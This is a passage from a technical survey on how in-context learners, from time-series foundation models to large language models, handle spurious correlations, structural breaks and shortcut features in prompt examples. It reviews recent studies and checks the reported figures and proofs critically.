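Other experiments found the opposite failure, in which a model underestimated real effects. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, simulated machines driven by random inputs, which ruled out confounding, and compared the predicted effect of changing the input with the true one. Chronos-2 predicted effects in the right direction but at only 33% to 80% of the right size. For a simple oscillator, its error was still 57% of the size of the effect with 8,192 samples of context, while a classical linear model of past inputs and outputs had an error of 2% with 256 samples.

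TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS hardly responded. In their standard form, both relate the output at each moment to the input at that same moment, so they cannot represent delayed effects. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input as covariates, TimesFM-2.5's response rose to between 81% and 108% of the right size but still had the wrong shape.

Additional training helped here too. After 26 minutes of training on 3,000 simulated series, Chronos-2's responses reached 83% to 96% of the correct size. Classical methods remained clearly better on most of the real machines that Won tested. The model also lost some of its general forecasting skill again.

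Won's findings are compatible with Bai's, because the same model can respond too weakly to a randomized input and too strongly to a confounded one. These two errors can cancel out. In the example above, least squares gives an effect of 1.43 instead of 1. A model that learned the same association but responded at 70% of full strength would give the correct value of 1 by accident. A response of the right size therefore doesn't prove that a model has found the causal effect.

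How much a model uses a covariate depends on the task. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, built a target as the square root of traffic plus electricity use minus the square of solar output. They gave the models all three series as covariates, including their future values. TabPFN-TS's error fell from 0.24 to 0.0008 with the longest context, while Chronos-2's error stayed at 0.19, as if it had received no covariates. Chronos-2 did use the covariate well when it was a copy of the target. It also benefited from weather data in a test by Ansari and colleagues on 1,582 German river basins, where a standard score for predicted river flow rose from 0.15 to 0.68 (1 is perfect).

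Forecasting models seem to have particular difficulty with delays. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimpleTimeBench, a set of simple forecasting tests. In one, the covariate is a copy of the target that runs 48 periods ahead, and the model must forecast the target's next 48 periods. The model sees only the covariate's past, but this contains the whole answer. The table gives the error on random walks relative to that of repeating the last observed value, which is the best forecast when a walk's future is unknown.

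| Model | Target alone | With an unrelated random walk | With the leading copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Moirai | 1.07 | 4.75 | 5.06 |
| Toto | 1.09 | 4.63 | 4.96 |

Chronos-2 gained almost nothing from a covariate that contained the answer. It also made little use of a real leading indicator, the flow of the Delaware River at a gauge about 14 hours upstream. The upstream data reduced its error by 6%, compared with 24% for DLinear, an 840-parameter model trained on the river. Chronos-2's network can use such signals, since fine-tuning on leading covariates reduced its relative error on random walks from 1.02 to 0.77, though copying would have reduced it to zero.

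### Do unrelated random walks mislead these models?

The middle column of the SimpleTimeBench table is close to a test for spurious regression. A model that fitted a slope between two unrelated walks and relied on it would forecast worse than one that saw only the target. The unrelated walk did not worsen Chronos-2's forecasts, but the leading copy barely changed them either. This may show only that Chronos-2 makes little use of a covariate's past, not that it can detect an unrelated walk.

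Adding covariates made the forecasts of two other models, Moirai and Toto, much worse, but probably not because of spurious regression. The leading copy, a perfect predictor, harmed them just as much. So did unrelated covariates in some datasets of independent noise, which has no persistence to produce a spurious relation. The two models have almost the same errors on several datasets despite their different designs. On piecewise-constant series, both have an error of 2.07 with an unrelated covariate and 2.25 with a leading one. This may indicate a fault in how the experiment passed several series to the models or scored the results. In the same study's tests on real data, which excluded outlying results, additional series made little difference to either model.

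Bai's simulations do not settle the question either, because X and Y move together through a real common cause and all the series return to their means. The average false effect of zero in randomized contexts suggests there is no systematic bias, but it does not rule out spurious regression, because slopes between unrelated random walks also average zero. A test has to look at each context separately. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which introduced TabPFN-TS, includes random-walk covariates, but they influence the target, and the model benefits from them.

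Bai's experiment comes closest to a direct test. It uses two physical devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose controls follow random walks. In the wind tunnel, X is the load on the intake fan, Z is the load on the exhaust fan, and Y is the air pressure. The two loads are unrelated over the whole record, so the full data give a reliable estimate of X's effect on Y, 16.4. But within a window of 576 periods the loads often correlate by chance, and a regression that omits Z then attributes part of the exhaust fan's effect to the intake fan. This differs slightly from the problem of unrelated random walks, because Z does affect Y.

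Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 barely reacted to these chance correlations. Bai predicted the bias in each window and measured how much the models' answers followed it. With Z hidden, the slope was 0.43 for least squares, 0.07 for Chronos-2 and 0.04 for TiRex-2. But both models also underestimated the real effect. Across the three levels of visibility, Chronos-2's answers averaged 33% to 47% of that effect and TiRex-2's averaged 18% to 22%.

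A weak response to X can reduce error when the data are misleading. With Z hidden, the typical error of least squares was 21.2, larger than the effect itself, while Chronos-2's was 13.1. Always answering zero would have given 16.4. Once the future of Z was known, least squares could adjust for it and had the lower error, 7.9 compared with 10.5 for Chronos-2. Because the loads were random walks, differencing the data would have avoided most of the chance correlation without weakening the response to X.

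Training on randomized series did not teach Chronos-2 to do this. With Z hidden, the version of the post-training that used more compute raised the model's average answer from 33% to 65% of the true effect. But its answers also followed the chance correlations more closely, with the slope rising from 0.07 to 0.41. Its typical error rose from 13.1 to 17.9, which is worse than always answering zero.

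## Can in-context learners tell when a relation has changed?

In the forecasting simulations above, the relation between X and Y stayed the same throughout each context. A longer record may contain a structural break, after which the older examples are misleading. A learner that detects the break can stop relying on those examples. It may also gain some causal evidence by comparing the periods before and after the break as two groups.

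### Testing for a break

The standard check for a break at a known date is the Chow test, which the econometrician Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. An analyst fits one regression to all the examples and records its sum of squared residuals, S. Separate regressions for the examples before and after the date give the sums S₁ and S₂. Two regressions always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With n examples and k coefficients per regression, the statistic is

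F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

Suppose there are 60 examples and two coefficients, an intercept and a slope. The pooled sum of squared residuals is 120, and the separate sums are 40 and 50. The numerator is 30/2 = 15, the denominator is 90/56 = 1.61, and F is about 9.3. Without a break, F would exceed about 3.2 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects a constant relation.

Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result when testing a known date may reflect a change at some other date. Economists therefore now usually treat the date as unknown, compute F for every plausible date and take the largest value. They commonly exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the record, where one of the two regressions would have too few examples.

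The largest of many F values will often exceed 3.2 by chance. The usual theory doesn't give a better threshold, because the date of a break has no meaning if there was no break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the distribution of the maximum. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), a note with the same title, gives a 5% threshold for two coefficients of about 5.9 on the F scale, compared with 3.0 for a fixed date in a large sample. If 9.3 was the largest value in the example, the test still rejects the hypothesis of no break.

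These thresholds assume that the features have a stable distribution. *Structural Breaks*, a lecture on forecasting (Hansen, 2012), tests for a break in a regression for American GDP. The p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106 when a simulation allowed for changes in the features and for the test's tendency to reject too often in small samples. A learner looking for spurious correlates needs to distinguish a change in the features from a change in a relation, since a hospital that starts admitting sicker patients has changed its inputs but not necessarily any relation.

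Spurious regressions can also cause false positives in break tests. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that tests designed for cointegrated series also reject the hypothesis of no change when the series are not cointegrated and nothing has changed. Regressing one random walk on an unrelated one gives a different accidental slope in each half of the record, which looks like a break.

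A record may contain several breaks. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, choose the break dates that minimize the total squared residuals, then test whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. Three breaks can be placed among 60 examples in over 32,000 ways, but all of these placements are made up of the same 1,830 possible segments. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, therefore use dynamic programming to find the best placement without trying every one. Adding breaks one at a time can stop too early if the relation changes and later changes back, because a single break then explains little. Casini and Perron therefore recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a maximum, usually five.

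### Averaging over possible dates

A learner that has to predict the next outcome doesn't need to settle on one date. It can make a prediction for each possible date and weight these by how probable the dates are. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied whether transformers can do this. Their examples follow

y_i = w₁·x_i + ε_i up to position n*, and y_i = w₂·x_i + ε_i after it,

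where w₁ and w₂ are vectors of slopes drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, and ε_i is Gaussian noise. The break position n* is unknown, but every position in some range is equally likely. The best prediction is

Σ_k α_k m_k,

where m_k is the ridge regression prediction from the examples after position k, and α_k is the probability, given all the examples so far, that the break came at k. This is again a Bayesian posterior mean, with the date of the break now part of the unknown task.

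For example, suppose a context has firmly established a slope of 2, the noise has variance 1, and any new slope would come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3. The next example has x = 1 and y = −1. The old slope predicts y = 2, which is off by 3, so this example is about 40 times more likely if there was a break just before it than if there was no break. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a break is now 98%. For another example with x = 1, the learner predicts −0.68, an average of the new estimate, −0.75, and the old slope, weighted heavily toward the new estimate. If y had been 1 instead, the example would have been about equally likely with or without a break, and the learner would have needed more examples to decide.

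Dudley and colleagues prove that a four-layer transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired:

1. The first layer computes running totals of the products of features and outcomes (xxᵀ, xy and y²) up to each position.
2. The second layer retrieves the totals at every candidate date and subtracts them from the latest totals. The differences describe only the examples after that date.
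3. The last two layers turn these differences into a ridge prediction and a probability for each date, and add up the weighted predictions.

The second layer needs one attention head per candidate date, so a network that knows the date can be much smaller.

The proof contains a slip in the probabilities. It drops the term for how well the old slopes fit the examples before each candidate break date, as if that term cancelled, but it varies because a later date assigns more examples to the old slopes. In the example above, the formula as written would give odds of nearly 6 to 1 against a break. The theorem still holds, because the missing term can be calculated from the totals that the second layer retrieves.

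### What happens at the break

The theorem shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Dudley and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of 30 examples, with a break at a random position from 10 to 20. They measured the error at each position in 5,000 test sequences that all had the break at position 12. Some networks received no information about the break. Others received the range of possible positions, the exact position in advance, or the exact position once the break had happened.

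Before the break, the network given the date in advance had the lowest error, because the others had to allow for an early change. At the break, its error rose to about that of a guess made without data, since it had no examples of the new relation. The other three still relied on the old slopes and did far worse. One step later, the network given the date after the event had caught up. The two without the date needed several more examples. The network given no information did about as well as the one given the range, as expected, since every training sequence had its break in that range.

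The networks also came close to the best possible predictions. Their error closely matched that of ridge regression on the current period alone when the date was known in advance, and that of the Bayesian average over dates when only the range of dates was known. The results were similar for sequences of 40 states from a linear dynamical system, in which each state depends on the previous one.

The size of the jump is harder to explain. Dudley and colleagues report that the errors at the break were almost ten times the no-data error. But if the old and new slopes are independent draws from the same distribution, predicting with the old slopes should at most double the expected squared error of predicting zero. The comparison may use a baseline other than the no-data error, or the slopes may have had a different distribution.

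Recovery time is a natural way to compare learners on such tasks. *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026) proposes it as the main measure of how well forecasting models adapt, and defines it as the number of steps until a model's error returns to its own level before the break. On its own, this measure would favor a model that always uses only the last few examples, which recovers quickly, partly because its error was already high before the break.

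### When old examples still help

Ignoring everything before the break is the best strategy only if the old relation carries no information about the new one. In another experiment, Dudley and colleagues set the new slopes, w₂, to the negative of the old ones, −w₁, plus a little noise. The best learner then estimates the old slopes, reverses their signs and uses the result as its starting point. The transformer with access to the break date closely matched this strategy, although the theorem covers only independent slopes.

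Old examples can help even without such a neat reversal. Hansen cites Pesaran and Timmermann's result that the best sample for forecasting after a break includes some examples from before it. Suppose the old slope is known exactly, the new slope differs from it by 0.5, and four new examples give an estimate with variance 0.25. Using only the new examples gives an expected squared error of 0.25 in the slope. Averaging the old slope and the new estimate gives 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, half as much.

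Language models face a similar choice in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026). In its text-based task, each stimulus has a correct response, and all the correct responses reverse together when a hidden context switches. A learner that memorizes pairs has to get each stimulus wrong before correcting it, while one that infers the switch can correct all of them after a single error. The paper reports that the behaviour of humans and language models converged on this task. Here too, the old examples remain useful after the change because the learner knows how the two sets of rules are related.

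### Forecasts with the dates supplied

Dudley and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, TabPFN, on real data, but they supplied the dates of the changes instead of having it detect them. For disease forecasts, they took windows of 30 periods around known policy changes from Thai records for 1980–2021. TabPFN received the other windows and the target window up to the start of the forecast as context, and predicted the next three values. Adding a column for the distance to the policy change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts that started shortly before the change. The advantage faded for later forecasts, as the model received more data from the new period.

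All versions of the model, including the one without dates, also received an indicator of whether the policy should raise or lower the number of cases. The added column therefore supplied the timing of a shift whose direction the model already had. This is useful if a government announces its policies in advance, but the experiment doesn't show that TabPFN can detect a break by itself.

The financial forecasts have the same limitation. Dudley and colleagues predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 index, and added as an input the number of business days to or from the nearest statement by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The error was lowest when this number was a plain count, slightly higher when it had a wave-shaped encoding, and highest when it was left out. A statement date is only a possible break, since the committee often leaves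 rates unchanged. The researchers did not test invented dates as a control, so some of the gain could come from having any regular calendar feature.

### Relations that drift

Some relations change gradually. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) studied regression tasks whose slopes drift according to w_i = γw_{i−1} + e_i, where e_i is random noise and γ is at most 1. Plain linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, adds up all earlier examples with equal weight, so its error on any task in a prompt does not depend on the order of the tasks, as *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves. Gated linear attention multiplies its memory by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new example, so an example loses influence as it ages. With λ = 0.9, an example ten places back counts 35% as much as the latest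 one.

Qin and colleagues derive the error for a one-layer network and find that the best λ is below 1 when the slopes drift. The best λ equals γ in two simplified cases, but in general it also depends on the noise and the number of features. Choosing λ well also mattered in simulations with ten features and 100 examples, and deeper networks did better, perhaps because their layers can track changes at different speeds.

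A fixed forgetting factor discounts examples only by age, so it cannot detect a change in the relation. After a sudden change, a network with λ = 0.9 needs about seven new examples before the old ones lose half their weight. It forgets at the same rate when nothing has changed, so even a very long context is equivalent to only about (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 19 equally weighted examples. Qin and colleagues used a single factor to keep the mathematics manageable. In the full architecture, the factor depends on the input, so a network could in principle forget faster after a surprising example.

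They also compared the two kinds of attention in GPT-2 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Gated attention with λ = 0.9 was more accurate, and they attribute this to its ability to adapt to changing data. But the relation between a review's wording and its sentiment does not change within a prompt of 20 examples, so the gain probably has another cause.

### What a break reveals about causes

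A detected break shows that a relation was unstable, but not whether it was spurious. Causal effects can change too. An antibiotic may shorten infections until bacteria become resistant, and the slope then changes even though the drug worked before. Boldea and Hall list many economic relations that have changed, including the response of interest rates to inflation, and cite the Lucas critique as a reason to expect such changes. A learner that discarded every relation with a break as spurious would also discard causal relations that had changed.

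The absence of a break doesn't show that a relation is causal either. A spurious correlate passes a Chow test if its relation to the outcome stays the same throughout the record, just as it passes the invariance test if that relation is the same in every group. In the hospital example, the slope of 0.5 on the number of tests holds until the doctors' habits change, which may happen just after the context ends. Hansen points out that the usual tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a record, which is the period that matters most for forecasting.

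A break is more informative if the learner compares several relations across it. Suppose the hospital begins to assign tests by lottery, and its records include severity of illness, which affects recovery in the same way throughout. The slope on the number of tests falls from 0.5 to 0, while the slope on severity is 1 in both periods. A learner that treated the two periods as groups and applied the invariance test would reject the number of tests as a sufficient explanation and accept severity.

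This use of the periods assumes that the break changed how the features arise but not how the outcome depends on its causes. If a new treatment arrived in the same month and halved the effect of severity, the test would reject severity as well. The break must also change the spurious relation, since a change in the number of patients alone would leave both slopes unchanged. The learner should not use the outcome to choose where to split the record. A learner that picks the date at which the slope on X changes most, and then applies the ordinary threshold of 3.2, will reject X too often. Taking the lottery date from the hospital's announcements avoids this problem.

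Dudley and colleagues trained their transformers on simulated data that did not reward such comparisons. The data contained no confounders, and in the main experiment every slope changed at the break, so the best strategy was to ignore the examples from before the break and fit the later ones. On confounded data, this strategy would replace an old spurious slope with a new one.

These networks were also trained only on sequences with exactly one break, so their results are weak evidence about false alarms in stable sequences or about models that never saw a break in training. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) broadens the training by generating tables from causal models whose links change over time, and reports that the network extrapolates such changes on new data better than existing methods. But a network can track a changing relation without identifying which features are causes.

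A network might learn more from a different kind of break. Casini and Perron describe partial structural change, in which some coefficients shift and others stay the same, so examples from both periods help to estimate the stable ones. If the breaks in pretraining mostly changed spurious relations and left causal ones alone, a network would predict better by giving more weight to slopes that had stayed the same across a break.

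## Do large language models pick up shortcuts from example prompts?

Language models differ from the learners described so far because the words in their input carry meaning. A prompt can state the task, and its examples consist of words that appeared in the model's pretraining data. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and both positive ones happen to end with the word "water". The query is a scathing review that also ends with "water". A model that labels it positive has used a shortcut, the usual term for a spurious correlate in language research.

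The four reviews fit two rules equally well, one based on sentiment and one on the word "water", so the answer depends on the model's prior. Adding more examples may not help. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that an ideal learner's error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the competing task that is hardest to distinguish from the right one. The proof assumes that the examples distinguish the tasks. If "water" appears in every positive review and no negative one, the examples can't distinguish the two rules, so the rate is zero.

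In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish "acquired" shortcuts, which come from the examples, from "instinctive" ones, which are preferences that a model brings to any prompt. For instance, a model may instinctively favour the label "positive" whatever the reviews contain, or the option in a particular position. An experimenter can tell the two apart by removing the cue from the examples and leaving the query unchanged, since only an acquired shortcut will then disappear.

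### Planted words

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), Tang, Kong and colleagues tested whether six models picked up shortcuts from prompts: two versions of GPT-2 and four of OPT, with up to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt had four labelled texts. The researchers added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every text in the prompt with one of the labels, then added the same trigger to test texts with the opposite label. When the trigger was a word, GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When it was the sentence, OPT-13B's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 96% to 62%.

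The trigger did little harm by itself. Adding it only to the examples mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than 4 points. These controls are necessary because irrelevant text can affect a language model even when it correlates with nothing. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts unrelated to the task improved the accuracy of models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, often as much as standard prompting methods did.

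Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but their figures give limited support for this. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the OPT models lost on average. The first two columns of results cover four classification datasets. The last covers two datasets in which the model had to extract a name or date. In those two, the trigger marked the right answer in the examples but a wrong one in the test.

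| Model | Word, classification | Sentence, classification | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

With the word, only the largest model stands out. With the sentence, size made little difference, and in extraction the two larger models lost less than the two smaller ones. The word lowered the small GPT-2's score by 1 point on average and the large GPT-2's by 34, but this gap may not be an effect of size, because the small version was near chance to begin with. On product reviews, the sentence lowered the small version's score by 43 points, close to the large version's 50.

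Other results suggest that the models were not estimating a correlation. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example reduced accuracy more than a trigger in half of them. Repeating the trigger within a text also increased the drop in accuracy, although the repetitions added no evidence about the label. The drop generally shrank as prompts grew from two to eight examples, even though the trigger remained a perfect predictor.

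### Two features that fit equally well

Nobody would intend "water" to determine the label, so using it is clearly a mistake. Si, Friedman and colleagues instead studied prompts in which a user could have meant either of two features, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). In one prompt, every positive review was about a film and every negative one was about a restaurant. Each prompt had 16 examples, and the researchers tested the models on 1,200 texts in which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

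The original GPT-3 and a version tuned to follow instructions were both much more likely to rely on sentiment than on features such as length or the presence of the word "food". When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, the original model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the tuned model relied on meaning.

The researchers then tried to make the tuned model follow the alternative feature, which it did in 30.5% of cases without help. An instruction raised this to 54.7%. Label words that named the feature, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1, raised it to 54.9%, and a stock explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%. Instructions did not help the original model.

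Another intervention changed half of the examples so that the two features disagreed and the label followed the alternative one. The alternative feature therefore predicted all 16 labels, while the default feature predicted only eight, no better than chance. A learner that relied on the examples would always have followed the alternative feature, but the tuned model did so only 51.6% of the time. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, similarly found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, but that models have difficulty fully overcoming preferences from pretraining.

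### Tests on newer models

No study appears to have repeated the planted-word test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether such a word would still mislead them. A related study, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), gave GPT-4o and three other models up to 100 examples of nine tasks, mostly built from artificial symbols, such as deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and fell fastest when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

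De Wynter attributes the decline to the models focusing too much on spurious features of the examples. But the experiment did not plant or identify any such feature, and the shifted cases differed in other ways, such as maze size, so the decline could have other causes. De Wynter also excluded models trained to reason before answering, which may behave differently.

In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) prompted models with eight examples from ordinary datasets and tested them on datasets designed to defeat common shortcuts. They compared examples with labels only, examples that also explained the correct label, and examples that explained every possible label. The last method beat both others on at least six of eight shifted datasets for each of five models.

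One of these datasets was PAWS, which contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. GPT-4o's accuracy on PAWS was 65.2% with labels only, 63.8% with one explanation and 70.9% with every label explained. But explaining every label lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 78.9% on question pairs like those in the prompt. By these figures, explaining every label improves overall accuracy only if more than about 46% of queries resemble PAWS, though accuracy varied by several points between random samples.

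The shortcuts in these tests probably came from pretraining, since eight randomly chosen pairs can hardly establish that shared words indicate a paraphrase. GPT-4o seems less prone to this shortcut than the original GPT-3. It scored 88% with labels only on HANS, a test in which shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence implies another.

### Names and instructions

A tabular model such as TabPFN does not use the meaning of its columns. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language model gains from this information. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were given examples from 20 scientific datasets with and without the variables' names. The names raised the median R², the share of variance explained, by 0.34 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100. The gain depended largely on the names matching the data. Attaching them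 to the wrong columns reduced the gain at five examples to 0.05, and names from an unrelated field lowered R² by 0.06.

Ma and colleagues also constructed tasks in which the effects of two inputs could not be told apart from the examples. For instance, a rectangular beam under a load bends in proportion to 1/(wd³), where w is its width and d its depth. In every example w and d were equal, so the examples fit 1/(w³d) just as well. For a query with w = 1 and d = 2, the two formulas give 1/8 and 1/2.

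Scores ranged from 1 for predictions that matched the relation implied by the correct names to −1 for predictions that matched the reversed relation. Over 25 tasks, the median score for each type of formula was between 0.61 and 0.98 with the correct names and 0 without names. Swapping the names made the median score negative. The examples did not determine which relation was correct, so the models relied on the names, and wrong names led them to the wrong relation.

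Si and colleagues found that prior preferences resist contrary evidence. This also holds for these models, but only for short prompts. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24, compared with −0.86 when there were no names. With 20 contradicting examples, the names had almost no influence. The models differed widely in how much they relied on names. On a scale where 0 means names have no effect and 1 means examples have no effect, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04. When the examples were ambiguous, their prediction errors were 17% and 46%, respectively, so relying on the names helped as long as they were right.

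Both inputs affected the outcome in these tasks, so the experiment does not show that names help a model recognize a spurious correlate. A column called "tests ordered" might let a model infer that doctors order more tests for sicker patients, which a column called "x1" could not do. But prior knowledge can also favour the wrong feature. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) found that models often predicted best when the prompt hid some information about what the data represented. The conflict between prior knowledge and the examples mostly disappeared with 1,000 examples. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a credit dataset on which a model scored 0.13 lower with the original column names than with values only, but the values-only version also lacked the surrounding template, so the names may not have caused the drop.

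General warnings seem to help less than specific information. In Ma and colleagues' study, asking the models to consider causal relationships raised the median R² by less than 0.001. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) asked models that read images to describe possible spurious features, then avoid them when answering. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the study's core set of misleading images from 16% to 42%, but guessing would have given about 41%.

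Instructions also matter less as examples accumulate, provided the examples identify the rule. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but approached that of normal prompts as the number of examples grew. If a shortcut fits every example, adding examples will not reduce the need for instructions, which remain the main way to specify the task.

### Similar examples

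Many applications select the examples for each query automatically. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which represents every text as a vector and picks the examples whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. The selected examples will often share a topic, which helps because a topic that is the same in every example cannot correlate with the label. But similar texts may also come from the same author or source, which reduces the effective sample size.

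Retrieving examples for a prompt can also strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a pool holds 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and "water" appears in 50 of the positive ones and five of the negative ones. Among eight reviews drawn at random, an average of 0.44 will contain the word, so most prompts will not show the correlation. If the query contains "water" and the retrieval method matches on that word, all eight reviews may contain it, and on average 91% of them will be positive. Even a model that ignores the word but follows the label frequencies will lean towards "positive". As in the hospital example, this lean helps only as long as the link between the word and the label holds.

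In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly for translation. They put five examples in every test prompt and varied how similar these were to the query, from random sentences to a paraphrase of the query with its correct translation. Models trained on similar examples became more accurate as similarity increased, while those trained on random examples hardly improved. But when the researchers shuffled the translations within a prompt, the models trained on similar examples were more likely to copy a translation that belonged to an unrelated sentence.

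In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Similarity may not have caused the drop, because models already did better without examples in these settings, and the retrieved examples were much longer and came from difficult problems.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) kept the number of examples and the template fixed and varied how well the examples identified the rule. In one task, the model had to name a person associated with a company. If every company in the prompt is run by its founder, the rule could be "founder" or "chief executive". Accuracy was higher with examples that identified the rule than with ambiguous ones, and the gap generally widened as prompts got longer. The number of examples is thus a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them.

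In some tasks, the examples are related by nature. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) has a model predict a feature of one language from what is known about its relatives and neighbours, which may share the feature because they inherited or borrowed it. For Northern Amis, the model's explanation cited the language's closest relative and a neighbouring language. The explanation therefore took relatedness into account, but it does not show whether the model gave less weight to two closely related languages than to two independent ones. It also referred to known features of Northern Amis itself, although the prompt contained none, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

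### Copies, templates and order

Near-duplicates make a coincidence look like a pattern to a learner that counts them as independent. If the word "water" has nothing to do with the label, four independent reviews that contain it have a 1/16 chance of all being positive, while four rewordings of one review have a 1/2 chance.

The same reasoning applies to templates and instructions. Tong and colleagues point out that an instruction copied into every example is only one piece of evidence about the task. Instructions that different people write independently each add evidence. In a controlled experiment, a transformer learned to tell from the correlations between a prompt's instructions how many were effectively independent. This suggests that training could teach a model to discount copies, but it does not show that general-purpose language models do so.

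A template that is the same in every example can't be a shortcut, because it doesn't vary with the label. Templates can become a shortcut if the examples come from two sources that use different templates and differ in how often each label occurs. Tang and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, biblical or Shakespearean English. When the style appeared with one label in the examples, accuracy fell on test texts that had the style but belonged to the other label.

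The order of the examples can affect a language model that gives recent examples more weight, though it would not affect least squares. If each example counts 90% as much as the one after it, and eight positive examples precede eight negative ones, the negative examples carry 70% of the total weight, compared with 53% if the labels alternate and the last one is negative. Grouping the examples by label also makes position a predictor of the label. A model that predicts the same label as the preceding example will in this case output "negative" whatever the query contains.

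The evidence on order is mixed. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the order of the examples moved accuracy from near state of the art to chance. De Wynter found that shuffling the examples made little difference, perhaps because the prompts were longer. But random shuffling almost never groups the examples by label. Of the 12,870 ways to arrange eight positive and eight negative labels, only two separate them completely. De Wynter also tested GPT-4o on prompts in which every example had the negative label. Its average accuracy was at least as high as with mixed labels, which suggests that it did not depend on comparing positive and negative examples.

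No study appears to combine group structure with a planted correlate in a current language model. An experiment could put the word "water" in four positive reviews out of eight examples and vary only whether those four are independent or reworded copies of one review. A model that recognized the copies should rely on the word less than it would if the reviews were independent. Adding a second source in which "water" appears in negative reviews would test whether the model uses the disagreement between sources to reject the shortcut.

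## Can training make an in-context learner ignore spurious features?

Most of the in-context learners described so far were pretrained on queries from the same source as the examples, so pretraining did not penalize them for using spurious correlates. One forecasting model relied on them less after post-training on randomized series, and TabPFN relied on them less after some changes to its context. Researchers can also design pretraining so that using a spurious correlate lowers a learner's accuracy.

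Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried this on the Waterbirds images, in which the background usually matches the bird. They used DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to turn each image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences of labelled embeddings. Each sequence had 512 examples, half from each class, and 10% of each class had the unusual background. They tested the transformer on queries split equally among the four combinations of class and background. The accuracies below are for the worst of the four.

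### Why ordinary training ignored the context

The network was first trained in the usual way, to predict each label from the examples before it. Accuracy was 87.0% with four examples in the context and 84.8% with 512, so the network was ignoring the context. Every sequence had the same task, so the network could store the relation between embeddings and labels in its weights. Training also didn't discourage it from using the background, which agreed with the label in 90% of the examples it had to predict.

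To make the network use the context, the researchers gave each sequence a different task by shuffling the 768 positions of the embedding. They used the same order for all images in a sequence and a new order for the next sequence. A position that helps to identify waterbirds in one sequence may be useless in another, so the network has to learn from the labelled examples which positions matter. An earlier attempt, which rotated the embeddings with 10,000 stored matrices, had failed because the network could still partly memorize the results. With shuffling, accuracy rose from 70.9% with four examples to 92.6% with 512.

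### Balanced queries

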